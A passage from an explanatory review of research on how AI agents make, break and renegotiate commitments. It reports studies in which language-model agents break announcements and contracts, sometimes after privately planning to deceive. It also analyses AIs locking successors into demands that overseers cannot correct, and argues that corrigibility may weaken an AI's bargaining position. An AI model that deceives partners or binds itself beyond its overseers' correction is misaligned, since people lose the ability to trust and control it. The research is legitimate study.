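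Each program was final for only ten rounds, so the experiment tested a series of short commitments, whereas Tennenholtz's theory assumes a single final one. After the first stage, the agents' programs read the opponent's code less, and the agents relied more on what they had learned from earlier stages, although the opponent could have changed its program.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had o4-mini write a program in response to another player's code, then test and revise it. In three simple games, the programs reached the best joint result almost immediately. In a harder game about gathering food, the results were unstable and got worse in later revisions. The study shows that models can coordinate by reading code, but it doesn't test whether they would resist a temptation to cheat, because the players wanted the same outcome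 in all four games.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Other experiments let agents make promises in words and then break them freely. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish. The researchers told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

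That figure probably overstates how often models would betray a partner. The researchers wrote the announcements and told the models to maximise their own payoff. Some departures also hurt nobody. Models departed from the announcements 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, compared with 38% when their gain would harm it.

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models chose their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.6 in one game to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick in another. In the games with the highest rates, the agents had usually written in their private plans that they would announce one thing and do another.

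Even so, a broken announcement was not always selfish. In the restaurant game, Llama agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second, after they had seen the results.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested a longer agreement, a contract between a caterer and a customer for eleven weeks of deliveries and payments. Nothing forced either side to follow it. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played both roles against a programmed partner that kept to the contract as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which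 typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived.

Breaches remained common even when a careful agent could have complied 95% of the time, so the difficulty of the contracts does not fully explain them. Some breaches might have become renegotiations if the rules had allowed it. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered everything it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, and then stopped. A human supplier might have asked for a higher price, but the players could not communicate after signing.

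### Contracts that the game enforces

Agents do better when something makes them keep their agreements. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes a board game in which players hand in a chip of the matching colour to enter each square. They start with few or no chips of some colours, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to hand in chips for each other's later moves, but can refuse when the time comes. Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. These rates include any cases in which a player had run out of the right chips.

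In another version, the players could first agree on a list of squares, and a program then transferred the chips. Their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In a third version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a separate model decided at each move whether it applied.

On boards where each player needed the other, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with the program, 61% with no contract, and 46% with the ordinary-language contract. Wyse and colleagues found that agents with the ordinary-language contract relied on it too much and made fewer of the extra deals they still needed.

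*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without support, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from full cooperation. They achieved 59% when they played the same partner repeatedly, and 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone could read. They did best, at 80%, when they could agree on payments based on each player's actions, which the game then enforced.

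In these experiments the agents could not reopen an enforced contract before it took effect, so the results show the value of a final agreement but not whether the agents would have reopened it given the chance. Finality is also a drawback when the contract contains a mistake. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip.

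### Reopening settled terms

There is little evidence on renegotiation itself. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the product. Once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller will do better to accept than to sell nothing. A seller who expects this will not adapt the product, and the two sides together lose a net gain of $4,000.

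A contract can solve the problem by giving the buyer an option to purchase at $15,000 and ruling out a sale at any other price. The buyer will then pay $15,000 for an adapted product but will not buy an unadapted one, so the seller earns $7,000 by adapting. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and propose a new price, it can offer $1,000 as before.

Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play the game 288 times under each set of terms. The table compares the models with people who played for money in an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz.

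| Terms | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| Option, no other sale possible | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, buyer may propose a new price | 67.2% | 0% |

When renegotiation was possible, the contract had less effect on people and none on the AI agents. Hoppe and Schmitz think that people feel entitled to the price in a contract, even if the buyer can avoid paying it. A seller might then refuse an insultingly low offer even when refusing loses money, and a buyer who expects this will offer more. The AI sellers showed no sign of this. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues offered 768 of them a price too low to cover the cost of adapting, and every one accepted.

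The result hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction to maximise profit, described the rules in plain language, or had a DeepSeek model play against GPT-6.1 Sol. In one variation, where the seller could name the price, the renegotiable contract was worse than no contract. Without a contract, every seller adapted the product because it could then charge about $22,000. With the renegotiable contract, no seller adapted, because the buyer could still insist on paying $15,000 for an adapted product. That would leave the seller with $7,000 after costs, while an unadapted product would sell for about $10,000.

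This is the most direct evidence that artificial agents may lose more than people do when a deal can be reopened. But the human and AI results come from separate studies, and the AI agents played only once, with a single new offer and no discussion. A seller that could argue, or that expected to meet the buyer again, might have held out for more.

### Who can release an agent from a promise

Renegotiation requires the consent of the right people, and an agent may be wrong about who they are. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated workplace chat. An AI assistant promises one employee to do something later, such as book a room once an agenda is final. Someone then tells the assistant not to bother. The promise exists only in words, and the assistant should drop it only if the employee, or someone with permission to decide, has cancelled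 it.

When a colleague without that permission cancelled the request directly, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 89%. Forgetting explains part of this, since GPT-6.1 Sol also dropped 17% of promises that nobody had cancelled, and Qwen3.8-27B dropped 31%. A one-paragraph policy on who could cancel made a large difference. With it, GPT-6.1 Sol checked with the employee in 98% of cases where someone else tried to cancel without permission.

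A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the opposite mistake in 69% of cases, carrying out the promise after the employee had cancelled it. It usually acknowledged the cancellation but still acted when the agenda was ready, so it had probably lost track of the change rather than refused it. Keeping a written record of their promises solved this problem for four of the five models that Wei and colleagues tested this way.

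None of these experiments found agents that regularly refused a change that would have helped both sides, but few gave agents the chance to refuse one. The sellers in the study by Yao and colleagues readily accepted low offers because the alternative was no sale. An agent negotiating over several rounds might refuse a useful change in the hope of getting a better one, but these experiments did not test that.

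### Why the rates may not last

The breach rates describe particular models, and developers replace models within months. The result for AI sellers may last longer, because they behaved as standard theory predicts for anyone who cares only about profit, and a more capable model with the same goal would probably do the same. GPT-4o, the oldest model Tewolde and colleagues tested, cooperated about half the time without support in most of the games, while the newer models almost always defected.

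The agents also played for points or imaginary money. A company whose agent withheld a real final payment might face a lawsuit or lose customers, which would give it a reason to prevent such breaches.

The owner's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Sajja and colleagues told their agents not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate of unprovoked breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But the agents earned less, so an owner has a reason to remove such an instruction once the other side has signed. A partner who cannot see the current instructions therefore learns little from the model's record in tests. Remote attestation could help if it covered the instructions and the owner could not change them afterwards.

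### Planned tests of rash commitments

These experiments mostly examine what agents do after making a promise or a contract. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, proposed testing how models decide which commitments to make. It plans to look for cases where models endorse commitments that would unwisely rule out a safe Pareto improvement, a later change that would leave every side at least as well off however they would otherwise have bargained. It also wants to find cases where models overlook such improvements or reason badly about them.

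The plan focuses on clear mistakes rather than on how models bargain in general, partly because training a model to avoid rash commitments might also make it delay useful ones. The Center expects that clear mistakes may appear in only a small share of high-stakes bargaining problems, and it is unsure how much it can learn about future models from current ones. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given substantial background material, but they describe this finding as anecdotal.

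## An AI that binds its successor to a demand

Rash commitments do the most damage when two sides make them at the same time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can build a successor AI to bargain in its place and lock it into demanding 60% of the resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out about the other's. Their successors would then be demanding a total of 120% of the resource.

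Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a fight would destroy most of it, leaving each side with 10. An AI that waits until it can check the other will accept 40 if it finds that the other is locked into a demand. If both wait, they split the resource evenly.

| First AI | Second AI | First AI gets | Second AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks in 60% | Locks in 60% | 10 | 10 |
| Locks in 60% | Waits | 60 | 40 |
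| Waits | Locks in 60% | 40 | 60 |
| Waits | Waits | 50 | 50 |

This is Chicken again, with waiting in place of swerving. If an AI thinks the other AI will lock with probability *p*, locking is worth 60 − 50*p* on average and waiting is worth 50 − 10*p*. Locking is therefore better if *p* is below one in four. Two AIs that each put the chance at one in five will both lock, and each will get 10.

More accurate beliefs would make a clash less likely but not rule it out. In the equilibrium where both AIs behave alike, each locks one time in four, so they clash one time in sixteen. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) does not assume that AIs' beliefs would be this accurate. An AI's past choices may be a poor guide to what it will do in a contest with much higher stakes, and each AI may have a reason to avoid learning more about the other before it commits.

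### Why agents hurry to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) traced that reason to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse for them. Reputation can restrain them, as when a child refuses to hand over lunch money for fear of more bullying later. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

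Which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned by the time it decides, not on clock time. If one AI locks in a demand on Monday and another locks in its own on Tuesday without having heard about it, the Monday commitment had no influence on the second AI. An agent can therefore protect itself from others' commitments by committing before it learns what they have done, or even before it thinks hard about what they might do. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing early, when it knows least.

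Even a commitment meant as self-defence can cause a disaster. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

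The two standards can differ only slightly. Suppose the first AI values its share of a resource in proportion to its size, while the second values its share at the square root of its size, so that a quarter of the resource is worth half as much to it as the whole. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7% of the resource, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If the first AI holds to the Nash solution and the second to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, their claims add up to 104.9%. They would fight over the extra 4.9%, and each would believe that the other was demanding more than its fair share.

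Kokotajlo expected AIs to be more exposed to this problem than people, because people can rarely make a lifelong commitment at will, while an AI might only have to alter its code. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was fortunate that she could not bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo was not certain that commitment races would be a serious problem for AI, and did not claim that disaster was likely, but thought the stakes justified much more work on preventing it.

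### A demand that gives way

An obvious remedy is to make the demand revocable. Each AI could instruct its successor to demand 60%, but to lower the demand to 40% if it finds that the other side has locked in an incompatible one. If both AIs do this, both successors drop to 40%, and they can split the remaining 20% equally, so that each gets 50%.

But suppose the second AI knows that the first has made a revocable demand. If the second also makes a revocable demand, it gets 50%. If it makes an irrevocable demand for 60%, the first AI lowers its demand to 40% and the second gets 60%, so the irrevocable demand is its best reply. The first AI can work this out in advance, so it would also prefer to make an irrevocable demand, provided it thinks the second is unlikely to make one. The payoffs are the same as in the table above, with a revocable demand in place of waiting, so making demands revocable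 leads back to the same problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives this as a reason why AIs that can make conditional commitments might still choose unconditional ones.

An AI could instead discourage high demands by accepting them only some of the time. If it accepts a demand for 60% with a probability just under four in five and otherwise fights, the other AI gets just under 50% on average, which is no better than an even split. This deters an AI that learns of the policy before locking in its demand. If the other AI has already locked in its demand, the policy comes too late to deter it and leads to a fight about one time in five.

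In another defence DiGiovanni describes, an AI that cannot yet make the commitment it wants visibly cuts itself off from news of the other AI's commitments. The other AI then gains nothing by rushing to commit, because a commitment cannot influence an opponent that does not know about it. Schelling's bargainers could similarly have refused to open their post. But the other AI may cut itself off too, and then neither will notice that their demands conflict.

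### A waiting period before commitments become final

A proposal called the Boomerang protocol would let agents take back a hasty commitment. Agents would publish their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain, and no commitment would bind until a fixed period had passed. Suppose the period is one minute. The first AI publishes a demand for 60% at noon, and the second publishes the same demand a second later, before seeing the first AI's demand.

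1. Before its minute is up, each AI decides whether to keep its demand or withdraw it, and publishes a hash of the decision so that nobody can read it yet.
2. The second AI's deadline is later, so it may make its decision depend on the first AI's. It can choose to withdraw if the first keeps its demand. The first AI may not make its decision depend on the second's.
3. After the deadlines both AIs reveal their decisions, and the system carries them out.

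If the first AI keeps its demand and the second withdraws, they get 60 and 40 instead of 10 each. The protocol settles which side should give way, which two revocable demands would not do. The second AI could still keep its demand and hope the first backs down, but it is not supposed to use that decision as a threat. Anyone who learns of a decision before the deadline may cancel the commitment, so an AI that showed its decision to its opponent would probably lose its demand.

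An AI might get round this rule by hiring a reliable outsider to publish the hash for it. It could announce that the outsider had instructions to keep the demand, and the opponent might believe this without having the proof needed to cancel. An AI that expected many future contests might also refuse to withdraw even when it came second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Each side would still hurry to publish first, although the side that came second would lose 10 compared with an even split, rather than the 40 it would lose in a fight.

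A more basic weakness is that the protocol binds only those who use it. An AI can avoid the waiting period by building and locking a successor on its own computers. To prevent this, the protocol would have to be so widely used, or so much more credible than the alternatives, that agents had little reason to avoid it. An AI that expected to win commitment races would oppose the protocol, so introducing it might be easier before anyone knew who was ahead.

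### Whether the successor would hold

All this assumes that the successor's demand cannot be changed. Suppose both successors have demanded 60% and a fight is about to leave each side with 10. If one successor lowers its demand to 40%, its side will get 40. If that successor shares its maker's goals, both will prefer this. If they can talk and either can change the instructions, they will drop the demand, just as Dewatripont's firm and workers drop the high severance pay. An opponent that foresees this will treat the demand as revocable, whatever the successor's instructions are.

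But the other side is in the same position, and each would rather the other gave way, because the side that holds out then gets 60. So if both locks can be opened, the two sides play a second game of Chicken, in which each waits for the other to open its lock while the fight gets closer.

An AI that wants its commitment to last could give its successor different goals from its own. Leskelä cites an example from economics, a manager whose job is to keep a company in the market rather than maximise its profits. Such a manager responds differently to a competitor's threats than the owners would. Similarly, a successor that saw no value in any share below 60% would not care whether its side got 40% or 10%, so it would have no reason to back down.

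The maker could still try to persuade the successor to drop the demand by offering it something else. The maker would gain 30 if the successor agreed, so it could offer up to that much of anything the successor wanted. A successor that wanted nothing except a 60% share could not be persuaded this way, but its maker would then depend on a system that was indifferent to the resource being destroyed.

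The opponent also has to believe that the successor has these goals. As Leskelä points out, a successor that differs from its maker only in its goals may be as hard to understand as its maker. The maker could instead train the successor for a single bargain while the opponent watched. But something would still have to carry out the deal, and that would probably require a more capable agent, which would be harder to check.

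The maker could also cut off contact with its successor, as in Schelling's example of a board of directors that could not meet for several months. This works only if the successor needs the maker's permission to change its demand. A successor that shares the maker's goals and can rewrite its own instructions will back down without asking. Cutting off contact also prevents the maker from correcting a mistake.

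The remaining option is a successor that nobody can alter, including the successor itself. Simple automatic devices come closest to this. Leskelä gives the example of the Soviet Union, which apparently prepared to retaliate automatically after a nuclear attack. Leskelä also notes that nuclear deterrence has nearly caused mistaken launches because nobody had planned for details such as unusual weather. The designer of such a device has to foresee every situation that might set it off, which is hardest when the other players are unfamiliar.

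AI might make automatic retaliation less crude. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which two great powers could each hand some decisions to AI systems that would retaliate even after deterrence had failed, but in proportion to the offence. Each power could also install a system that would damage its own side if that side broke their agreement. The other power would still have to verify what these systems would do, so it would need to predict the government's AI instead of the government.

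### Merging into one successor

Two AIs could also build a single successor together. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trade requires bargaining and enforcement. A merger avoids some of this, but the merged company's owners must keep paying to make managers and staff act in the company's interest. AIs might avoid this second problem if they created a new AI that maximised a weighted average of their utility functions (the scores they give to possible outcomes) and gave it everything they owned.

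Dai thought this would also make verification easier. Each AI would need to check the new one only while they were building it, whereas proving what code an existing AI is running is much harder. Neither side would need to trust the other during the handover. They could program the new AI to act as the first AI would if the second failed to hand over its resources, and vice versa, so neither would gain by holding back.

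If both original AIs then shut down, nobody is left to renegotiate the deal or renege on it. In this respect a merger is a firmer commitment than a contract, a hash or a locked successor. But it only enforces an agreement the two sides have already reached. They still have to choose how much weight each side's goals get, and two AIs that would each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource could just as easily lock in demands about those weights.

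A weighted average may also fail to represent the deal that both sides want. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), one AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn at least 60% into staples. Neither places any value on a smaller share. Suppose their joint resources would give the paperclip plan a 90% chance of success and the staple plan an 89% chance. A merged AI that gave both goals equal weight would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both would gain from a merged AI that tossed a coin to choose a plan, which would give each about a 45% chance of getting what it wants.

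However, a merged AI that maximised the average score would have no reason to abide by the coin toss. If the toss favoured staples, it would still expect to score slightly higher by making paperclips. Merging removes the parties who could renegotiate the deal, but the new AI has its own reason to break it. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational by the standard definition may agree to merge only into an AI that is not rational by that definition.

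Differences in belief can cause the same problem. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe and can pay $1 to try a combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of a different combination, so each expects 2.7 from trying its own and would do so. An AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying either one, and leave the safe alone. The original AIs would foresee this and choose not to merge.

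Rivals could jointly build an enforcer instead of merging fully. Forethought illustrates the possible benefit with an example in which the US and China each have an even chance of becoming dominant. The winner would get 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, whereas an even split would give it 5,000. The countries have to commit to the split before they know who will win, because the likely winner will later want to break the deal. In a commitment race, however, early commitment creates the danger.

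The countries might jointly create an AI-controlled military force strong enough to defend the deal, with both helping to design the AI systems. In the past, any enforcer that powerful would have been too tempting to capture. Forethought thinks AI controllers could in principle resist tampering and be easy to verify. It is unsure whether such a deal would be possible, but is more hopeful than not.

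### Doubts that AIs can bind themselves better than people

Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) goes further, arguing that if AIs can merge, they may coordinate far more easily than people do and will not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Much of this depends on how well AIs can understand each other.

Leskelä doubts that they will, because the most capable AI systems have come from training large models rather than from a theory of how intelligence works. These models may be as opaque as brains. People share an evolutionary history that adapted them to live together and judge each other's honesty. AIs trained in different ways by different developers might have less in common, and so might be worse than people at making themselves believed.

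Several of the proposed shortcuts are hard to apply to neural networks, which do not have a separate list of values that two AIs could average. An AI may learn little more from another AI's code than a person learns from another person's brain scan. Developers often train their systems in similar ways, but that may not be enough for cooperation, since people resemble each other even more closely and still fail to cooperate. An AI could run a copy of its opponent to see what it would do, but it would have to contain the copy, which people also find hard. Two AIs could build a joint successor without an explicit utility function by training it on examples of the compromise they had negotiated. But they could not be certain from watching the training how the successor would behave, so the advantage Dai saw in checking a new AI during construction may be smaller than it seemed in 2008.

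Leskelä's survey covers a wider range of mechanisms and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them.

| Mechanism | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readable minds | AIs inspect how each other makes decisions | Trained systems may be too opaque |
| Central arbitrator | A much more capable system judges whether each AI means what it promises | Running it may cost more than the deals are worth |
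| Network of trust | An AI that two others trust vouches for each to the other | Trust depends on which AIs happen to share designs or histories |
| Automatic device | A simple mechanism acts without further decisions | It cannot express complicated deals or adapt to surprises |
| Delegate | An agent with different goals bargains for its maker | The delegate may be as hard to read as the maker |
| Reputation | An AI that breaks its word loses later deals | Good conduct in small deals may not predict conduct in large ones |

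Reputation may be an especially weak guarantee among agents that plan far ahead. An AI that intends to betray its partners when the stakes are high enough has reason to be honest until then, so a long record of kept promises is little evidence of its intentions. If winning the largest contest would eliminate the other players, the winner may have no later deals to lose. A program that can copy itself and hide is also harder to punish than a person.

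A central arbitrator would have to be far more capable than the AIs it judged. Even then, it might not fully understand how they worked and might have to look for small inconsistencies in their behaviour and history. Leskelä suggests that AIs might build the arbitrator together, so that none could secretly bias it, and that they might need it only during an unstable early period. But *Conditional Recall* (2025) warns that mediators may also act strategically.

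Differences in ability make all of these checks less reliable. An AI that understands some area better than its inspector can hide its intentions in that area, or hide preparations it has made elsewhere. Searching for such preparations uses up some of the gains from the deal, so it may not be worthwhile for small deals.

Leskelä allows that this could change. AIs might eventually redesign themselves to be more compact and easier to read, because credible promises would bring them more trade. The earliest powerful AIs would then be poor at committing themselves, and their successors would be better at it. Some pairs of AIs would also trust each other much more easily than other pairs would. Commitment races might therefore be most dangerous while AIs can already bind their successors but cannot yet check each other quickly.

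### Commitments by an AI that people can correct

Many people who work on AI safety want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. Dai pointed out that such an AI apparently could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or that was corrigible in a different way. The same problem affects other commitments, because people who can rewrite an AI or the successor it builds can also release it from any demand. An opponent will then consider what those people would want once a fight was close, and they would probably rather have 40 than 10.

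Dai saw this as a problem for AI safety, because corrigible AIs might lose out to others that can bind themselves. The disadvantage would be smaller if people controlled both AIs in compatible ways. For example, the two AIs could merge into one that accepts changes only when both groups of overseers approve. Neither group could then renege alone, although they could still renegotiate together.

The ability to correct an AI also has a value of its own, as the 60% example illustrates. Suppose the AI's goals or instructions are wrong with probability *m*, and that if they are wrong, whatever it wins is worth nothing to the people it acts for unless they can correct it. Take a case that favours finality, in which the opponent would give way to a final lock but would demand 60% from an AI whose overseers could make it back down. On average, the final lock is worth 60 × (1 − *m*) to those people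 and the correctable AI is worth 40, so the final lock is better only if *m* is below one third.

If a mistaken AI with 60% of the resource would do as much harm as a sound one would do good, the limit falls to one in six. Any chance that the opponent has also locked in 60% lowers the limit further. So people should want an AI to make a final commitment only if they are confident both in its goals and in their judgement of the opponent. Early in a commitment race, they are unlikely to have good reason to be confident in either.

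The parties to a deal can keep some power to correct it without leaving that power entirely to one side. Forethought suggests that they could agree to cancel the deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, judged it to have been unwise given what they knew when they made it. They could also limit the deal to a fixed term, such as 20 years, and negotiate again towards the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a fixed term gives each side a reason to build up its strength before the new negotiation, because whichever side is stronger by then will get better terms.

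A requirement for human approval can also fail if no human is able to give it. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, developers forbid their AI to change its values without human permission. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give permission, the AI could not change its values, even in a way that would make the conflict less destructive for both sides. The developers could have avoided this by adding an exception that allowed only that kind of change, and only when the AI could not reach a human.

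## Programs that renegotiate when their demands clash

If an AI promises to lower its demand to avoid a disastrous clash, an opponent who knows about the promise can exploit it by refusing to give way. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a more limited remedy for program games. Each player's program keeps its original demand but includes instructions for replacing a clash with a result better for both sides. The players write these instructions before they know whether their demands will clash.

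### How two sensible programs miss a meeting

In the paper's main example, two people, here called Ann and Bob, have AI assistants arrange a meeting between them. Each submits a program that can read the other's code and then chooses one of three time slots. The meeting takes place only if both programs choose the same slot.

| What the programs choose | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
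| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ann thinks Bob will probably submit a flexible program that chooses slot 1 if Ann's code is exactly "always choose slot 1", and otherwise chooses slot 2. This would be sensible for Bob because it gets him slot 2 if Ann will give way and avoids a clash if she won't. But Ann's best reply to it is "always choose slot 1", which earns her 3, while any other program earns her at most 1.

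Suppose Bob's program either is flexible or always chooses slot 2. Ann then does best by insisting on slot 1 whenever she thinks Bob's program has more than a one-in-three chance of being flexible. If Bob reasons the same way about her, Ann's program always chooses slot 1, Bob's always chooses slot 2, and they miss the meeting.

Each player chose the best program given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. Game theorists call this a subjective equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because either player could have gained by giving way.

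Agreeing on a compromise beforehand might not work either. A coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would be worth 2 to each. But if each thinks the other is 80% likely to be flexible, each expects 2.4 from insisting and will reject the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the same point about Chicken, where two drivers who both expect to win have no reason to accept a lottery with even odds.

### Instructions for a clash

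A renegotiation program has two parts. One is a default program, which can be any program the player might otherwise have submitted. The other is a rule that replaces some results with Pareto improvements. In plain words, the whole program works like this:

```
Read the other program.
If it is also a renegotiation program:
    Work out what the two default programs would do together.
    If both programs' rules replace that result with the same improvement:
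        Play my part of the improvement.
    Otherwise:
        Play my part of the original result.
Otherwise:
    Run my default program against the other program.
```

Suppose Ann's default is "always choose slot 1", Bob's is "always choose slot 2", and both have a rule that replaces any clash with slot 3. Ann's program checks that Bob's is also a renegotiation program, that the defaults clash, and that both rules replace this clash with slot 3. It then chooses slot 3. Bob's program does the same, so Ann and Bob each get 1 instead of 0.

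If Bob had submitted "always choose slot 2" without the extra instructions, Ann's program would have chosen slot 1, and they would have missed the meeting. Ann therefore concedes nothing to an opponent who has not agreed to make the same concession. If both programs have this rule, both people do at least as well as they would with their defaults, whatever those defaults are, so adding the rule is a safe Pareto improvement.

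Renegotiation can make a conflict less destructive without settling the dispute. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 plans, DiGiovanni describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands that its own values make up 50% of the successor's. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs keep these demands, but if the demands clash, both programs propose that each side try to take over without using a doomsday device.

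### Whether one player would add the instructions alone

Ann has to decide whether to add the instructions without knowing whether Bob has added them. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that, under an assumption about her beliefs, Ann never expects to lose by turning her program into a renegotiation program that keeps the old one as its default. There are three cases.

- Bob's program does not renegotiate. Ann's default runs, and she gets what she would have got anyway.
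- Bob's program renegotiates but has a different improvement in mind. The result of the two defaults stands, so again nothing changes.
- Bob's program has the same improvement in mind. Ann does at least as well as before, and may do better.

Sometimes Ann will expect the same payoff whether or not she renegotiates. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that in that case players choose to renegotiate, because it gives them more chances to coordinate.

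The assumption about beliefs is that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. Ann has to be certain that if the two programs do not renegotiate, Bob's will treat hers exactly as it would have treated her default. Her own default must also treat Bob's renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated his default. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it implausible that a player would respond differently to a renegotiation program when that program does not respond differently to the player.

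However, the flexible program in their own example would violate the assumption if it compared code character by character. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob's program is flexible, a 10% chance that it always chooses slot 2, and a 10% chance that it chooses slot 2 by default but will renegotiate to slot 3. If her program always chooses slot 1, she gets 2.4 on average, and adding renegotiation instructions should raise this to 2.5. But the flexible program chooses slot 1 only if the other program's code is exactly "always choose slot 1". Ann's renegotiation program has different code, so the flexible program would choose slot 2, and her average would fall to 0.1.

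The punishment could happen without Bob intending it. To avoid it, his program would have to recognise Ann's default inside her longer program and respond to that default.

### Which improvement?

Proposition 2 holds for any improvement the players have in mind, so it does not help them choose the same one. If Ann replaced a clash with slot 1 and Bob replaced it with slot 2, the clash would stand. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced safe Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* and pointed out this selection problem.

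In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2024) describe two countries that would rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight a war over it. One accepts only a lottery that matches its chances of winning the war, while the other accepts only even odds. They may go to war because they cannot agree on the lottery's odds.

Part of the solution is for each program to name a set of acceptable results instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks a result from the overlap, and it never picks one if another is better for one player and no worse for the other. Suppose that after a clash Ann's program accepts slots 1 and 3. If Bob's accepts slots 2 and 3, they meet at slot 3. If Bob's also accepts slot 1, the overlap contains slots 1 and 3, and the rule picks slot 1 because it is better for Ann and no worse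 for Bob. Naming both slots lets Ann keep her chance of getting slot 1, her favourite, and still fall back on slot 3.

The players also have to use the same rule for picking from the overlap, but they have little reason to argue about which one. If a rule tends to favour Ann, Bob can make up for this by naming a smaller set. DiGiovanni and colleagues compare choosing the rule to choosing a programming language, where people need to agree on one but don't much mind which.

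### Why the sets must depend on the other program

A player may want to accept a result from some opponents but not from others. Suppose Ann wants to discourage clashes, so her program responds to a clash by accepting only a lottery with an 80% chance of slot 1 and a 20% chance of no meeting. The lottery is worth 2.4 to Ann and 0.8 to Bob, who would have done better by giving way at the start.

Bob's program might be accommodating, which here means it accepts either this lottery or slot 3. Or it might be stubborn and accept only slots 2 and 3. The table shows what Ann gets after a clash.

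| What Ann's program accepts | Bob's program is accommodating | Bob's program is stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery only | 2.4 | 0 |
| The lottery or slot 3 | 2.4 or 1, depending on the shared rule | 1 |
| The lottery, and slot 3 only if Bob's program is stubborn | 2.4 | 1 |

If Ann's program always accepts slot 3, she gains 1 against a stubborn program but may lose 1.4 against an accommodating one. She might therefore leave slot 3 out of the results her program accepts. If her program can first read which results Bob's would accept, it can add slot 3 only when doing so cannot make her worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this method conditional set-valued renegotiation.

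### The least each player can count on

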